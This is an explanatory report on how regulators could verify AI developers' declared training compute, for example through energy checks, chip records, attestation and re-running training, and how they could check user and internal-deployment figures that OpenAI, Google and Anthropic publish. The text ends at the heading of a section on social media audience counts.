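An outside paper, *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025), applied its own formulas to the published size of the model. It predicted 2.9 × 10^24 operations and about 2.5 million chip hours. DeepSeek reported 2.8 million chip hours for all stages of training, which is about what a model of this size should need. Outsiders can confirm the size because DeepSeek released the model and anyone can count its parameters, but they have to trust DeepSeek for the token count and the chip hours.

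If DeepSeek had used twice as many tokens as it reported, the reported chip hours would imply 69 per cent utilisation. That is implausibly high, so the company would have had to understate its chip hours as well. If the hours are right, even 60 per cent utilisation would put the total at only 5.7 × 10^24 operations, below the European threshold of 10^25. At the original 35 per cent, reaching the threshold would have taken about 8 million chip hours, three times the number reported. The published figures could therefore be substantially wrong and the run would still fall below the threshold.

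DeepSeek's report also gives a training cost of $5.576 million, which news coverage widely quoted as the price of building the model. The company multiplied 2.788 million chip hours, for all stages of the final training, by an assumed rent of $2 an hour. The rent is hypothetical, since the report describes the cluster as DeepSeek's own. The report says the total excludes "prior research and ablation experiments on architectures, algorithms, or data". (An ablation experiment removes or changes part of a system to see what difference it makes.) The total also leaves out salaries. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* put the cost at $2.9 million for only slightly fewer hours, because it assumed a lower price for computing. Since the dollar figure depends so heavily on the assumed price, a regulator would do better to ask for chip hours.

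**A rough energy check.** An H800 chip draws up to about 700 watts, so 2.664 million hours at full power would take 1.9 gigawatt-hours (GWh) for the chips alone. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which explains how the research group estimates the size of data centres, multiplies chip power by 1.74 for some types of server to cover the other computing equipment, then by up to 1.4 for cooling and other losses. With those factors, the run would have used about 4.5 GWh, or an average of 3.5 megawatts over 54 days.

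A regulator with the meter readings could use them to estimate the chip hours. A reading of 9 GWh would suggest that the chips ran for twice as long as DeepSeek reported, or that other equipment shared the meter. The check is approximate because chips don't always draw their full power and overheads vary between sites. It also tests only the hours, not the number of operations performed, which could differ considerably between two runs that used the same amount of energy.

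### Records that other parties hold

Comparing a developer's figures with one another can't expose a company that falsifies all of them consistently, as Erben and colleagues acknowledge. A regulator needs records from someone other than the developer to detect that.

| Record | Who holds it | One training run or total capacity? |
|---|---|---|
| Chip sales | Chip makers and resellers | Total capacity |
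| Invoices and usage data | Cloud companies | One run, if the developer rented a cluster only for that run; otherwise total rented capacity |
| Electricity readings | Utilities and data-centre operators | One run, if the chips had their own meter and did nothing else; otherwise the whole site |
| Permits | Local governments | Planned capacity |
| Satellite images | Image companies | Installed capacity |

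Chip sales records can be used to estimate the most computing a company could have done. At 40 per cent utilisation, DeepSeek's 2,048 chips would have needed almost four years to reach the American threshold of 10^26 operations, so a regulator that knew the company had no other chips could rule out a training run of that size. Zhao and colleagues write that their network design could have connected 16,384 chips, but that "policy and regulatory constraints" kept the number to just over two thousand. A regulator could check that statement against sales records, though these would miss rented, resold or smuggled chips.

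Sales records rule out very little for the largest companies. Meta has announced the acquisition of 350,000 H100s, which could perform about 10^27 operations in three months, ten times the American threshold. Chip makers do not have to disclose such sales to AI regulators, though Erben and colleagues suggest requiring disclosure for large transactions. A 2023 United States executive order instead required companies to report any cluster with a theoretical peak above 10^20 operations a second, roughly 100,000 H100s. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

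**Cloud invoices.** Cloud companies know how many chips a customer rented, for how long, and whether a fast network connected them. Tens of thousands of connected chips rented for several weeks would suggest a large training run. If the developer rented them only for that run, the invoice gives the run's chip hours, counted by a company that had its own reasons to count them correctly. Otherwise it gives an upper limit, because the customer may have used some of the time to run finished models or left the chips idle.

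A developer could split a run between several cloud companies so that no single invoice looked large. Invoices are also much weaker evidence when the developer and the cloud company belong to the same group, as at Google, and they don't exist for a company like DeepSeek that trains on its own chips. European regulators have the further problem that about three-quarters of data centres are outside Europe. Erben and colleagues therefore suggest that developers voluntarily ask their cloud companies for the data and submit it as proof of compliance. This would help honest developers clear up doubts, but it wouldn't expose dishonest ones, because they wouldn't take part.

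The EU's AI Act requires a model's technical documentation to include its known or estimated energy consumption. The provider writes that figure too, but a regulator could compare it with the utility's bill, which comes from outside the company. The readings would have to be detailed enough to separate the training cluster from everything else at the site, which a monthly total for a large campus would not do.

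Epoch AI combines permits and satellite images in a public database of AI data centres. Its researchers look for cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and electrical substations, which together distinguish a data centre from a warehouse. They count the cooling units and their fans, estimate how much heat the units can remove, and convert this into the power available to the computers. They then divide by the power each chip needs, including its share of the power used by other equipment, to get the number of chips. If the company hasn't said which chips it uses, Epoch infers the type from estimates of what the owner had recently bought.

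Permits provide a cross-check on estimates of a data centre's capacity. At a Google data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, Epoch's researchers counted seven cooling towers with two large fans each, and estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts. A permit gave the towers' water flow, which converts to almost the same figure. Air-quality permits list the backup diesel generators, whose combined capacity often matches the site's peak demand. But the largest new sites increasingly install much less backup power than they use, so generator capacity alone can understate their demand.

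According to Epoch, 80 per cent of its estimates of computer power should fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. When its researchers compared the cooling model with other evidence, the results fell between 77 and 118 per cent of the reference values. They had already used those values to tune the model, so the range probably overstates its accuracy. Manufacturers' specifications suggest that real cooling capacity could be anywhere from half to twice the estimate. The researchers also report mistaking air-cooled condensers for cooling towers at Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, which led to an estimate of 1.5 gigawatts, an unrealistic figure for a building of that size.

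Even a good estimate only shows what a site could do. One hundred megawatts of computer power would support about 82,000 H100s, using Epoch AI's factor for the other equipment. At 40 per cent utilisation, they could perform 10^26 operations in about 36 days, or between 25 and 50 days if the power estimate is wrong by a factor of 1.4. A regulator would learn that the owner could have crossed the American threshold, but not whether it did. The site might have spent those weeks on experiments or on answering customers' questions, which Epoch notes data centres also do. Epoch often can't tell which company is using a site, because rental agreements are secret.

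The database is also incomplete. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* page reported 86 sites with an estimated 44 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity. By December the estimate was 46 per cent, with a plausible range of 30 to 79 per cent. Epoch warns that it may miss sites below 100 megawatts. On the same assumptions, a 20-megawatt site could reach 10^26 operations in six months, so a company wouldn't need a giant data centre to hide a run just over the threshold. Maps of the largest sites also go out of date quickly, because the record for computing capacity at a single site has been doubling every seven months.

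Erben and colleagues would keep satellite monitoring as a last resort for companies suspected of persistent fraud, because it could seem intrusive. That worry is weaker for permits and commercial images, which researchers already use openly. A lack of expertise may be the greater obstacle. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* points out that Epoch's published method doesn't explain in detail how to analyse the images, and that the research firm SemiAnalysis sells a similar model instead of publishing it. A regulator would have to train its own analysts or pay others to do the analysis.

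### Does the model perform too well for its declared compute?

Erben and colleagues propose a check that needs no records from the developer. Models trained with more compute generally predict text better, which also raises their benchmark scores. A regulator could therefore estimate a model's training compute from its scores and investigate any model that scores unusually well for its declared total. The regulator could also use this check on a model whose developer had declared nothing.

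DeepSeek described the base model of DeepSeek-V3 as the strongest open-source base model available, trained with less than a tenth of the compute of Meta's largest Llama 3 model. A regulator who estimated V3's compute by comparing its results with Llama's would have suspected that DeepSeek had hidden most of its training. Yet the published token count, chip hours and model size are consistent with one another. DeepSeek attributes the difference to efficiency, and much of the saving comes from V3 activating only 37 billion parameters for each token, while the Llama model uses all 405 billion.

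The main objection to the check is that developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less compute. A regulator using an old baseline cannot distinguish a threefold gain in efficiency from a threefold understatement of compute. Comparing models released at about the same time would help, but it would not account for a sudden breakthrough at one company. Distillation and training on the benchmark questions can also raise a model's scores without adding much to its compute total. Erben and colleagues themselves report that compute only weakly predicts average performance across many tasks and does not reliably predict performance on any single task.

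The check still takes little effort and can help regulators decide which developers to question first, provided they treat a high score as a reason to request records and not as evidence of a false filing. It would work better if regulators knew how fast efficiency was improving. Erben and colleagues ask whether enforcement authorities could pay for experiments to measure this, since testing each new technique's effect on the largest models is prohibitively expensive.

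## Can the chips themselves confirm how much compute was used?

A developer can falsify all its own records consistently, so a regulator would prefer evidence that the developer doesn't write. AI chips already produce some, using secret keys that sign messages and counters that record the chip's activity. With Nvidia's current chips, an outsider can confirm which chip is replying and which software it has loaded. Nobody can yet get a trustworthy total of the operations a chip performed, because the counters were designed to help engineers find faults, not to resist tampering by the chip's owner. Researchers have proposed several ways to solve this problem, but most have not been built.

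### What a signed message from a chip proves

Remote attestation relies on digital signatures. A chip holds a private key that never leaves it, and anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the chip signed a message and that nobody has altered the message since.

Ansari (2026) reports in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that Nvidia fuses keys onto the H100 during manufacture. Each time the chip starts, it checks that its firmware, the built-in software that controls the hardware, carries a valid signature. The system also records measurements of the firmware and driver. These are hashes, short fingerprints that change if even one character of the software changes.

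A checker then sends the chip a nonce, a random number used only once. The chip returns a report containing the nonce and the measurements, signed with its private key. Because the nonce is new, the owner can't change the software and then send a report saved from before the change. The checker verifies the signature, follows a chain of certificates back to Nvidia to confirm that the key belongs to a genuine chip, and compares the measurements with known-good values. A user's post on Nvidia's developer forum, *What do "Driver" measurements from NVIDIA RIM Service actually measure?*, describes much the same sequence.

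Nvidia runs the comparison as an online service. According to Nvidia's *Architecture Overview*, the service receives the chip's report, fetches the known-good values from a second Nvidia service and returns a signed result. Customers can use it through Fleet Intelligence, a free monitoring product for owners and tenants of Nvidia's data-centre chips. A small program on each server collects the signed measurements daily or on demand, and the customer sees a pass or a fail. Fleet Intelligence monitors Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, but it doesn't offer attestation for Hopper, the generation that includes the H100.

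A pass is good evidence that a genuine Nvidia chip replied and that it was running approved firmware, but it doesn't show how much computation the chip performed. Nvidia produces the known-good values when it builds the firmware, so the comparison works only for values that should be identical on every healthy chip. It can't verify a count of operations, which changes as the chip runs. A thousand H100s could pass every day whether they were idle or together performing up to 8.5 × 10^22 operations a day.

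Attestation also can't reveal chips that aren't connected to the service. A company with 50,000 chips could enrol only 40,000 and show a regulator that all 40,000 passed.

Attestation could still make other measurements more trustworthy. If approved firmware counted operations and put the total in the signed report, the regulator would know that the owner had not replaced the counting software. Nvidia's service doesn't do this, but several of the proposals below depend on the idea.

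### Counters, power meters and network taps

The H100 already has counters for floating-point operations, instructions, memory accesses, power and the data it exchanges with other chips. Ansari calls them the cheapest basis for a compute meter and the weakest against a dishonest owner, who can access them through firmware. They might be enough for domestic regulation of cooperative companies. A regulator could collect the readings every month and compare them with the developer's declared totals.

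A purpose-built meter would be harder to cheat. One design that Ansari reviews would scatter up to 10,000 small security blocks across a chip, each with an allowance that falls as the chip computes. Together the blocks would use less than 1 per cent of the H100's transistors, so the chip has room for them. But no working prototype exists. By one estimate, development would take 18 months to four years, and it would be another four years before enough of the new chips were in use.

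Power readings are available now. BLOOM, a language model released in 2022, drew an average of about 150 kilowatts during training, and large training runs typically sustain such a load for weeks. But climate simulations and other scientific computing can produce similar readings, and Ansari found no published study of how often power readings would raise a false alarm.

Software that combines data on power use with network and chip activity does better. In one set of tests it identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten model designs, but nobody has systematically tested it against an owner who disguises the work. Even with 95 per cent accuracy, most of the jobs it flags may be something else if AI training is rare. Suppose a university computing centre runs 1,000 jobs, of which ten are AI training, and the software is right 95 per cent of the time about both training and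 other jobs. It would flag nine or ten of the training jobs and about 50 others.

Estimating the number of operations from power use is harder still. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper led by researchers at the American research organisation RAND, notes that a chip's utilisation can range from below 1 per cent to about 90 per cent. The energy used per operation depends on the number format, the amount of data moving to and from memory, and the cooling. Meta saw its training speed vary by 1 to 2 per cent with the time of day.

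Network taps copy a sample of the data that passes between servers or chips. An analyst can check whether the traffic fits the declared job, since training a large model across thousands of chips produces different traffic from answering customers' questions. Capturing everything would require new hardware, because some of the fastest links are proprietary or packaged with the chips. Taps further from the chips are easier to install but miss more traffic. If the traffic is encrypted, the developer has to hand over the keys.

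### Accounting for every chip-hour

Compute accounting starts from the whole set of chips instead of one training run. The developer declares everything the chips did, including experiments and customer service, and the checker tests whether the declared work fills the available time. In the simplest version that Baker and colleagues describe, the checker counts the hours for which chips were active, perhaps from electricity meters on the servers, and calculates how many of those hours the declared work explains:

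Chip-hours explained = declared operations ÷ (peak operations per hour × utilisation)

Suppose 10,000 H100s are active for 30 days, or 7.2 million chip-hours, and the developer declares 10^25 operations in total. At 40 per cent utilisation, those operations would take about 7 million chip-hours, so the declared work would account for almost all of the chips' active time.

The result depends heavily on the assumed utilisation. If the developer's engineers reached 50 per cent, the declared work took only 5.6 million hours, and the developer could have used the remaining hours for another 2.8 × 10^24 operations without leaving a visible gap. The checker could guard against this by assuming 60 per cent, but an honest developer running at 40 per cent would then seem to have 2.5 million unexplained hours, about 35 per cent of the total.

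How much this matters depends on the size of the company. The 2.5 million unexplained hours could account for about 5 × 10^24 operations, half the European threshold of 10^25. At a company with ten times as many chips, the same percentage of unexplained hours could amount to 5 × 10^25 operations in a month, which would reach the American threshold in two months. Baker and colleagues accept that measuring chips from outside is most useful where a small amount of undeclared work would not be a major concern.

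They offer two refinements. The checker could estimate operations from each chip's power draw, after allowing for calculations that chips repeat during training to save memory. Or it could compare each chip's pattern of power use and data traffic with what the declared job should produce. This comparison might reveal that a supposed customer-service cluster was training a model, though the developer might be able to design a hidden job that imitates the expected pattern.

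A developer could also hide work by overstating how much harmless computing it did. It might report the same customer-service job twice, or submit a program full of calculations that it never ran. The checker therefore needs evidence that the declared work took place, in addition to compute accounting.

### Re-running part of the work

The most direct test of a declared training run is to repeat part of it. Developers regularly save the model's parameters during training, as checkpoints. A checker can pick two neighbouring checkpoints at random, train the earlier one on the declared data with the declared code, and see whether the result matches the later one. To check which model served customers, the checker can resubmit a sample of recorded questions to the declared model and compare its answers with the recorded ones.

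This idea, called proof-of-learning, dates from 2021. In 2023 the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed adapting it for regulation. As Ansari describes the proposal, firmware on each chip would periodically save the model's parameters, calculate a hash of them, and either store the hash or send it to a server the inspector trusts. Inspectors would later visit a sample of chips and ask the developer for a training record that matched the hashes. Because the chips had recorded the hashes during the run, the developer could not make up a false record afterwards. Shavit considered zero-knowledge proofs, which can prove a statement without revealing the information behind it, but found them too inefficient at this scale. He suggested that both sides agree on a neutral cluster of computers for the checks. He left designing a secure and efficient protocol to later research.

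Also in 2023, Choi and colleagues developed proof-of-training-data, which tests whether a model was trained on the data its developer declared. According to Baker and colleagues, one defence makes the starting parameters and the order of the data verifiably random, so that the developer cannot arrange them to produce a result chosen in advance. Another checks for memorisation, which is stronger for examples the model was trained on recently. If a checkpoint shows no such memorisation of the examples supposedly used last, the training record is probably false. Choi and colleagues supported these defences with experiments, but Baker and colleagues describe the tests so far as limited. The defences also rest on observed behaviour, not mathematical proof, so somebody may find a way around them.

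Reinforcement learning is a particular problem because the model produces its attempts during training, so they can't be shuffled in advance. As developers use more of their compute for this stage, the randomised order protects a smaller share of it.

Even an honest run doesn't repeat exactly. Chips round off numbers, and thousands of them working in parallel may add the same numbers in a different order each time, which gives slightly different results. A checker must either force the chips to work in a fixed order or learn how much variation is normal. Baker and colleagues think controlling the variation adds little overhead when a finished model answers questions, and report that in some training experiments the variation was small compared with the signs of cheating. Neither claim is based on a test on a frontier training run.

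### The newer designs

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes sealing each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second, simpler "guarantee processor". Everything that enters or leaves the AI chip would pass through this processor, which could count operations and sign the totals. The processors could also combine their counts and confirm that a model took fewer than a stated number of operations, without revealing the exact figure. If somebody opened the enclosure, the device would erase its signing key and might also destroy the chip.

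This comes closest to what a regulator needs for a compute threshold. It would also allow the stronger claim that a particular set of chips had never trained any model above the threshold. But that claim would cover only the sealed chips, and a developer could own others. Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version is technically feasible, but they warn that early versions may have to be less secure and check only simpler rules.

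*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes monitoring the cables that connect a data centre to the outside world instead of the chips. A device would calculate a hash of all the data that enters or leaves and send only the hashes to the checker, while the developer kept the original data. Months later the checker could ask for a particular record, confirm that it matches the hash and have a secure facility re-run the work that supposedly produced it.

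The device also scrambles the timing of messages and the unused parts of their labels, where a developer might hide information. Passive optical splitters let both sides watch the same signal, so neither has to trust a processor that the other supplied. The design would make it difficult to get an undeclared model or its answers out of the building through the cables, but it would not stop a developer from training one. Someone would still have to prevent people from carrying the model or its answers out on a disk. Cankaya and colleagues expect that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration in a few months.

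Baker and colleagues describe six layers of verification: security features in the chips, network taps, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Each layer should be able to detect a violation on its own, so a developer would have to defeat all of them. The three that rely on people need no new technology. Baker and colleagues think developers could probably get around the technical layers until substantial further research is done.

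| Method | State in late 2026 | What it would show |
|---|---|---|
| Attestation | On sale | Which chip replied and what software it had loaded |
| Activity counters | In existing chips, but not secure against the owner | Approximate work done |
| Workload classification | Tested with cooperative users | Whether a job looks like AI training |
| Re-running training segments | Tested in limited experiments | Whether part of a declared run took place |
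| Compute accounting with sensors | Design | Whether declared work fills the chips' time |
| Guarantee processor | Design | Signed compute totals |
| Traffic fingerprinting | Detailed specification | Whether declared work matches what entered and left |

Most of these designs are intended for use between rival states, which could spend years and large budgets on cheating. A state regulator overseeing a company could accept weaker technology, because cheating would require help from employees who might report it, and breaking a seal could itself be an offence.

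### How many chips would an inspector need to check?

An inspector doesn't have to examine every chip. Suppose a fraction f of a company's chips did undeclared work, and inspecting any one of them would reveal it. A chip picked at random is clean with probability 1 − f. If the inspector picks n chips independently, the probability that all of them are clean is (1 − f)^n. The probability of finding at least one offending chip is therefore:

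1 − (1 − f)^n

If 5 per cent of the chips did undeclared work, inspecting 59 at random gives a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of them, because the chance of missing them all is 0.95^59, just under 0.05. If only 1 per cent did, the inspector needs to check 299. For the same 95 per cent chance, the number of inspections needed is about three divided by the fraction of chips that did undeclared work.

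The total number of chips does not appear in the formula, so 59 inspections work as well for a million chips as for ten thousand. But 5 per cent of a million is 50,000 chips, and 50,000 H100s at 40 per cent utilisation could perform 10^26 operations in about two months. To catch a group of 5,000 chips among a million, an inspector would have to set f at 0.5 per cent, which requires 598 inspections. Inspectors should base f on how many hidden chips it would take to do enough work to matter.

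The same rule applies to a data centre's traffic records. Cankaya and colleagues calculate that 3,200 random checks would have a 96 per cent chance of detecting false entries if 0.1 per cent of the records were false. The rule also means that a developer can reduce the compute needed for re-running by saving more checkpoints. Re-running 59 segments takes about 6 per cent of the original compute with 1,000 checkpoints and about 0.6 per cent with 10,000, although each false segment is then a smaller part of the run.

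The inspections have to be independent and reliable. Fifty-nine chips from one rack have probably done the same job, so inspecting all of them reveals little more than inspecting one. If each inspection has only a 50 per cent chance of revealing undeclared work, the inspector needs 119 inspections instead of 59.

Most importantly, the inspector needs a full list of chips to choose from. Suppose a company has 100,000 chips and uses 5,000 of them for undeclared work in a building it has not disclosed. If its list includes only the other 95,000, the inspector could examine every chip on the list and find no sign of the undeclared work.

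A chip registry would give each advanced chip a unique identity and track it from the factory through every sale to its destruction. Ansari considers this achievable in the near term, partly because fewer than two dozen factories could make chips below 14 nanometres in 2023. Baker and colleagues propose that inspectors trace a random sample of chips to check the records. They expect chips already sold to be harder to register, because someone would have to find out who owns them and where they are.

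Nvidia already has part of such a list, because it collects the unique identity and internet address of chips that use its attestation service. But Nvidia does not make every AI chip. Google designs its own and uses many of them itself, so a list from Google would be no more independent than its cloud invoices.

### Location checks and the Chip Security Act

American lawmakers have been moving towards compulsory chip tracking for another reason, to stop smuggling to China. Members of both parties introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed it in 2026, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*. The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026) reported that by November the Senate had included the act in its version of the annual defence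 bill, though the Trump administration had not endorsed it.

The Act would direct the Commerce Department to require a location-tracking or inventory-monitoring mechanism for advanced AI chips sent abroad. Chipmakers would also have to tell the government if they suspected that chips had reached prohibited users, according to The Standard's *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*. On 3 December 2026, the last senator whose approval was needed agreed to put the Act in the final defence bill, according to unnamed people quoted in Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. Congress still had to pass the bill, but it has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

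On 30 November, before any law required it, Nvidia announced that specialist AI cloud companies outside the United States would have to use Fleet Intelligence, so that American export officials could audit the identity and location of their chips. The system then covered more than 100,000 chips, a small share of the total. Baker and colleagues cite an estimate that Nvidia shipped nearly four million data-centre chips in 2023 alone. Nvidia will also inspect some sites in person, but it has not disclosed any penalties for customers that refuse, as TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* points out.

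One common way to check a chip's location is to time its signed reply to a signal. In Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*, the researcher Erich Grunewald explains that a server at a known place sends the signal and the chip answers with its authenticated identity. Signals cannot travel faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if the round trip takes 10 milliseconds or less, the chip must be within 1,500 kilometres of the server. A chip that was supposed to be in Kuala Lumpur but was really in Shenzhen, about 2,500 kilometres away, would need at least about 17 milliseconds to answer a server in Kuala Lumpur. An owner can delay a reply to make a chip seem further away, but can't make it seem closer unless another device answers for it, which the key in the chip is meant to prevent.

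Engineers have demonstrated this method of location checking on H100s. Ansari cites an estimate that several dozen servers could support it worldwide for less than $1 million over several years. Location checking is therefore much further developed than compute metering, mainly because locating a chip is a much simpler problem than measuring how much compute was used.

But a location check cannot show what a chip is doing. A chip can stay in the approved building in Malaysia while it trains an undeclared model. Some Chinese companies already rent Nvidia chips in overseas data centres instead of importing them, and those chips would pass a location check. Congress has considered a separate bill on remote access for this reason.

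The Act would also do little for the state laws on frontier AI, because it covers exported chips and a developer that trains its models in Texas or California uses chips that stay in the country. Its main value for checking compute would be as a precedent. If exporters had to keep an inventory of chips abroad, lawmakers could extend the inventory to domestic chips, and a regulator could draw random samples from it.

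### Old chips, secrets and a single supplier

An owner keeps its chips for years, so it has plenty of time to tamper with them. Security features on high-performance chips have a mixed record at best. Baker and colleagues cite a graduate student who broke an Intel security module with a laptop in 2020, despite its high certification. Manufacturers usually can't fix hardware flaws after the sale. Baker and colleagues, like Ansari, therefore put more hope in detecting tampering than in making it impossible, using seals, cameras and occasional inspections as nuclear inspectors have long done.

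Older chips are a more immediate obstacle. A regulator can add power meters and some network taps to existing data centres, but it can't add a new key or a secure counter to a chip that lacks one. Replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. For several years, any signed count of operations would cover only a developer's newest chips, and a developer could move work it wanted to hide to the old ones. The regulator would have to use electricity meters to account for the older chips' compute.

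Trade secrets limit which checks developers will accept. To re-run training, a checker needs the model, data and code, which are among an AI company's most valuable assets. One way to protect these is confidential computing, in which the hardware keeps data encrypted from everyone except an approved program. The UK's AI Security Institute tried a version of this in a pilot with Anthropic and the software group OpenMined, but for safety tests rather than checking compute. In April 2025, Petrie and colleagues wrote that confidential computing did not yet work for jobs spread over several Nvidia chips, and that Nvidia had suggested its next generation would support this. Another way is a small, guarded computing centre in which the checker controls the machines and the developer controls what information leaves. Power readings and chip-hours reveal much less, so developers have weaker grounds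 for withholding them.

Regulators would also depend on one company for most of this evidence. Nvidia installs the keys, signs the known-good values and runs the service that checks chips against them, and it sells chips to the developers that a regulator would be checking. Intel, a rival, says its own attestation service sends evidence from Nvidia chips to Nvidia for checking and issues no result if Nvidia's service is unavailable. A regulator could run the comparison on its own computers, but it would still need Nvidia's keys and known-good values. Power meters and network taps from other suppliers would give it a second source of evidence.

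## How can user and deployment figures be checked?

Chip records can show that a data centre was busy, but not how many people it was serving. That number depends on how the developer defines "user".

In September 2026 OpenAI referred to "our collective 1.2B weekly users". The phrase specifies the period, but not what somebody must do to count as a user, which products the total covers, or whether a person who uses two of them counts twice. "Collective" suggests a total across several products. The Russian news agency ПРАЙМ nevertheless reported the figure as 1.2 billion people using ChatGPT every week (*Число еженедельных пользователей ChatGPT достигло 1,2 миллиарда человек*, 2026).

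### Seven ways to count one customer

A hypothetical firm buys 100 chatbot seats, or paid places for its employees. In one week, 40 employees use the chatbot, and 60 use it over the month. Among the 40 weekly users, 25 use both a phone and a laptop, and 15 also log in to a personal account. The firm runs 20 automated agents, programs that carry out tasks through the chatbot under their own log-ins. It has also built a help service for its website on the same model, and 5,000 customers use it that week.

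| What the developer counts | "Users" |
|---|---|
| People active in the week | 40 |
| Accounts active in the week | 55 |
| People active in the month | 60 |
| Devices active in the week | 65 |
| Accounts active in the week, including agents | 75 |
| Paid seats | 100 |
| People reached in the week, including through the website | 5,040 |

Each of these counts is correct, and companies publish several of them. OpenAI has reported more than 9 million paying business users, which is probably a count of seats. Google prefers monthly figures for its Gemini app, and The Next Web's *Pichai opens Cloud Next 2026 with $240B backlog, 750M Gemini users* (2026) reported 750 million for April. The same article reported two billion users for AI Overviews, the summaries that Google places above its search results. Many of those people never chose to use an AI system.

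PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Approaches 1 Billion Weekly Active User Milestone* (2026) reports that by July Gemini had 950 million monthly users and ChatGPT was approaching a billion weekly users. ChatGPT's lead was larger than the small gap between these figures, because anyone who uses a service in a given week also counts towards its monthly total.

OpenAI has changed how it describes its user count. In October 2025 it reported 800 million "weekly ChatGPT users" (OpenAI, 2025). On 31 July 2026 it announced that "our models now reach more than one billion active users", without saying over what period they were active. That total covered ChatGPT, the coding tool Codex and a workplace product, according to The Korea Times' *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). The September phrase specified weekly users again but named no product.

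Adding Codex can't have made much difference, because OpenAI put it at just over 2 million weekly users earlier in 2026. The pace of growth is more puzzling. ChatGPT had 900 million weekly users in February and took five more months to reach a billion, according to Herald Business' *OpenAI reaches 1 billion users*. It added the next 200 million in two months, a monthly rate five times as high. Students returning from the summer holidays may account for some of that, or OpenAI may have started to count people who use its models through other companies' products, but nobody outside OpenAI can tell from the published figures.

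OpenAI's developer counts for 2023 and 2025 measure different things. In *OpenAI DevDay 2025 live blog*, Willison (2025) noted that Altman compared 2 million "weekly developers" in 2023 with 4 million who "have built with OpenAI" by 2025. The second figure is a running total, which can't fall even if every developer leaves, so the comparison doesn't show that the number of active developers doubled.

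The same ambiguity could matter under the EU's AI Act, which sets a threshold of 10,000 registered business users for wide reach. A provider with 200 corporate customers and 60 seats at each has 12,000 users if employees count, but 200 if only businesses do. The Act refers to business users "established" in the Union, which suggests it means businesses, but a provider would want that confirmed before filing a number.

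### How much of the work does AI do inside the company?

Developers also deploy their models internally, often before anyone else can use them. The figures they publish about this are even harder to compare than user counts.

In April 2026 Google's chief executive wrote in *Cloud Next '26* (Pichai, 2026) that 75 per cent of all new code at Google was "AI-generated and approved by engineers". The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written* gives the share as 25 per cent in October 2024 and 50 per cent by autumn 2025. Pichai's definition requires an engineer's approval, but he didn't say what unit Google counts. It could be lines, characters or whole changes to a program, and a line that an engineer half-typed and the software completed might or might not count as AI-generated.

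The share of code written by AI can rise without AI taking over work people used to do. If engineers write 100 lines a day and AI adds 300 more, the AI share is 75 per cent, even though the engineers write as much as before. A post on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, guessed that even a 90 per cent share would less than double engineers' productivity, because AI makes it easy to produce code of very little value. Anthropic, which reported in June that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of its code, has found that human review is now the bottleneck, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

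Outsiders could check the share fairly easily. Software companies keep a record of every change to their code, and the AI tools can log what they wrote. A checker who traced 400 randomly chosen changes back to those logs could estimate a 75 per cent share of changes to within about four percentage points. Google's claims about speed are harder to check. Pichai wrote that engineers and agents had finished one complex code migration six times faster than was possible a year earlier, and Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company’s new code is AI-generated* (2026) called the time claims "pretty impossible to fact-check". Nobody did the same migration without the agents for comparison.

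In September 2026 Anthropic published a more ambitious measure, the share of its AI research and development that Claude "leads". It uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works with no human involved. According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, AI at AL3 does large portions of a task under close human direction, while at AL4, the "leads" level, it completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. Anthropic put 26 per cent of the work at AL4 in August, up from less than 1 per cent in February. It put more than 90 per cent of the August work at AL3 or above, and none at AL5.

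Epoch AI wrote the scale, so Anthropic couldn't shape the levels to suit its results, and other developers could use them too. But the ratings still depend on judging where "large portions" ends and "most" begins. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, based on Slack messages and other internal documents.

Even an unbiased rater would distort the result. If it rated 10 per cent of the lower-level work as AL4, and 10 per cent of the AL4 work as something lower, it would report an AL4 share of 26 per cent when the true share was 20. Random mistakes probably explain little of the rise, though, because the February figure shows that the rater wrongly rated at most 1 per cent of that month's work as AL4. This assumes that the same model rated both months in the same way. A tendency to favour Claude in borderline cases is harder to rule out, since much more of the work may have been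 borderline by August.

Park (2026), in *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개*, a summary for South Korean programmers, says that outside verification of the index would require a method that other companies share and a check of the rating model by a third party or another company's model. Anthropic also reported that safety work took 6 per cent of its research computing in one week of July, or 12 per cent of the part that AI led. To check those shares, an outsider would need to know the definition of "safety" and be able to reclassify a random sample of the jobs. A single week is also weak evidence for the whole year, particularly when the company chooses the week.

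In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, Anthropic promised evaluators from several organisations the kind of access its internal risk teams have, and asked them to monitor these figures. An early example is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which covers how much AI is speeding up the company's research. METR could publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR's agreement allowed it to disclose the removal, so readers know that an independent evaluator saw the evidence, but they can't repeat the analysis. METR also reported that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations.

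### Two counts that were wrong

Social media companies have published audience figures for much longer, and some of their mistakes are well documented.

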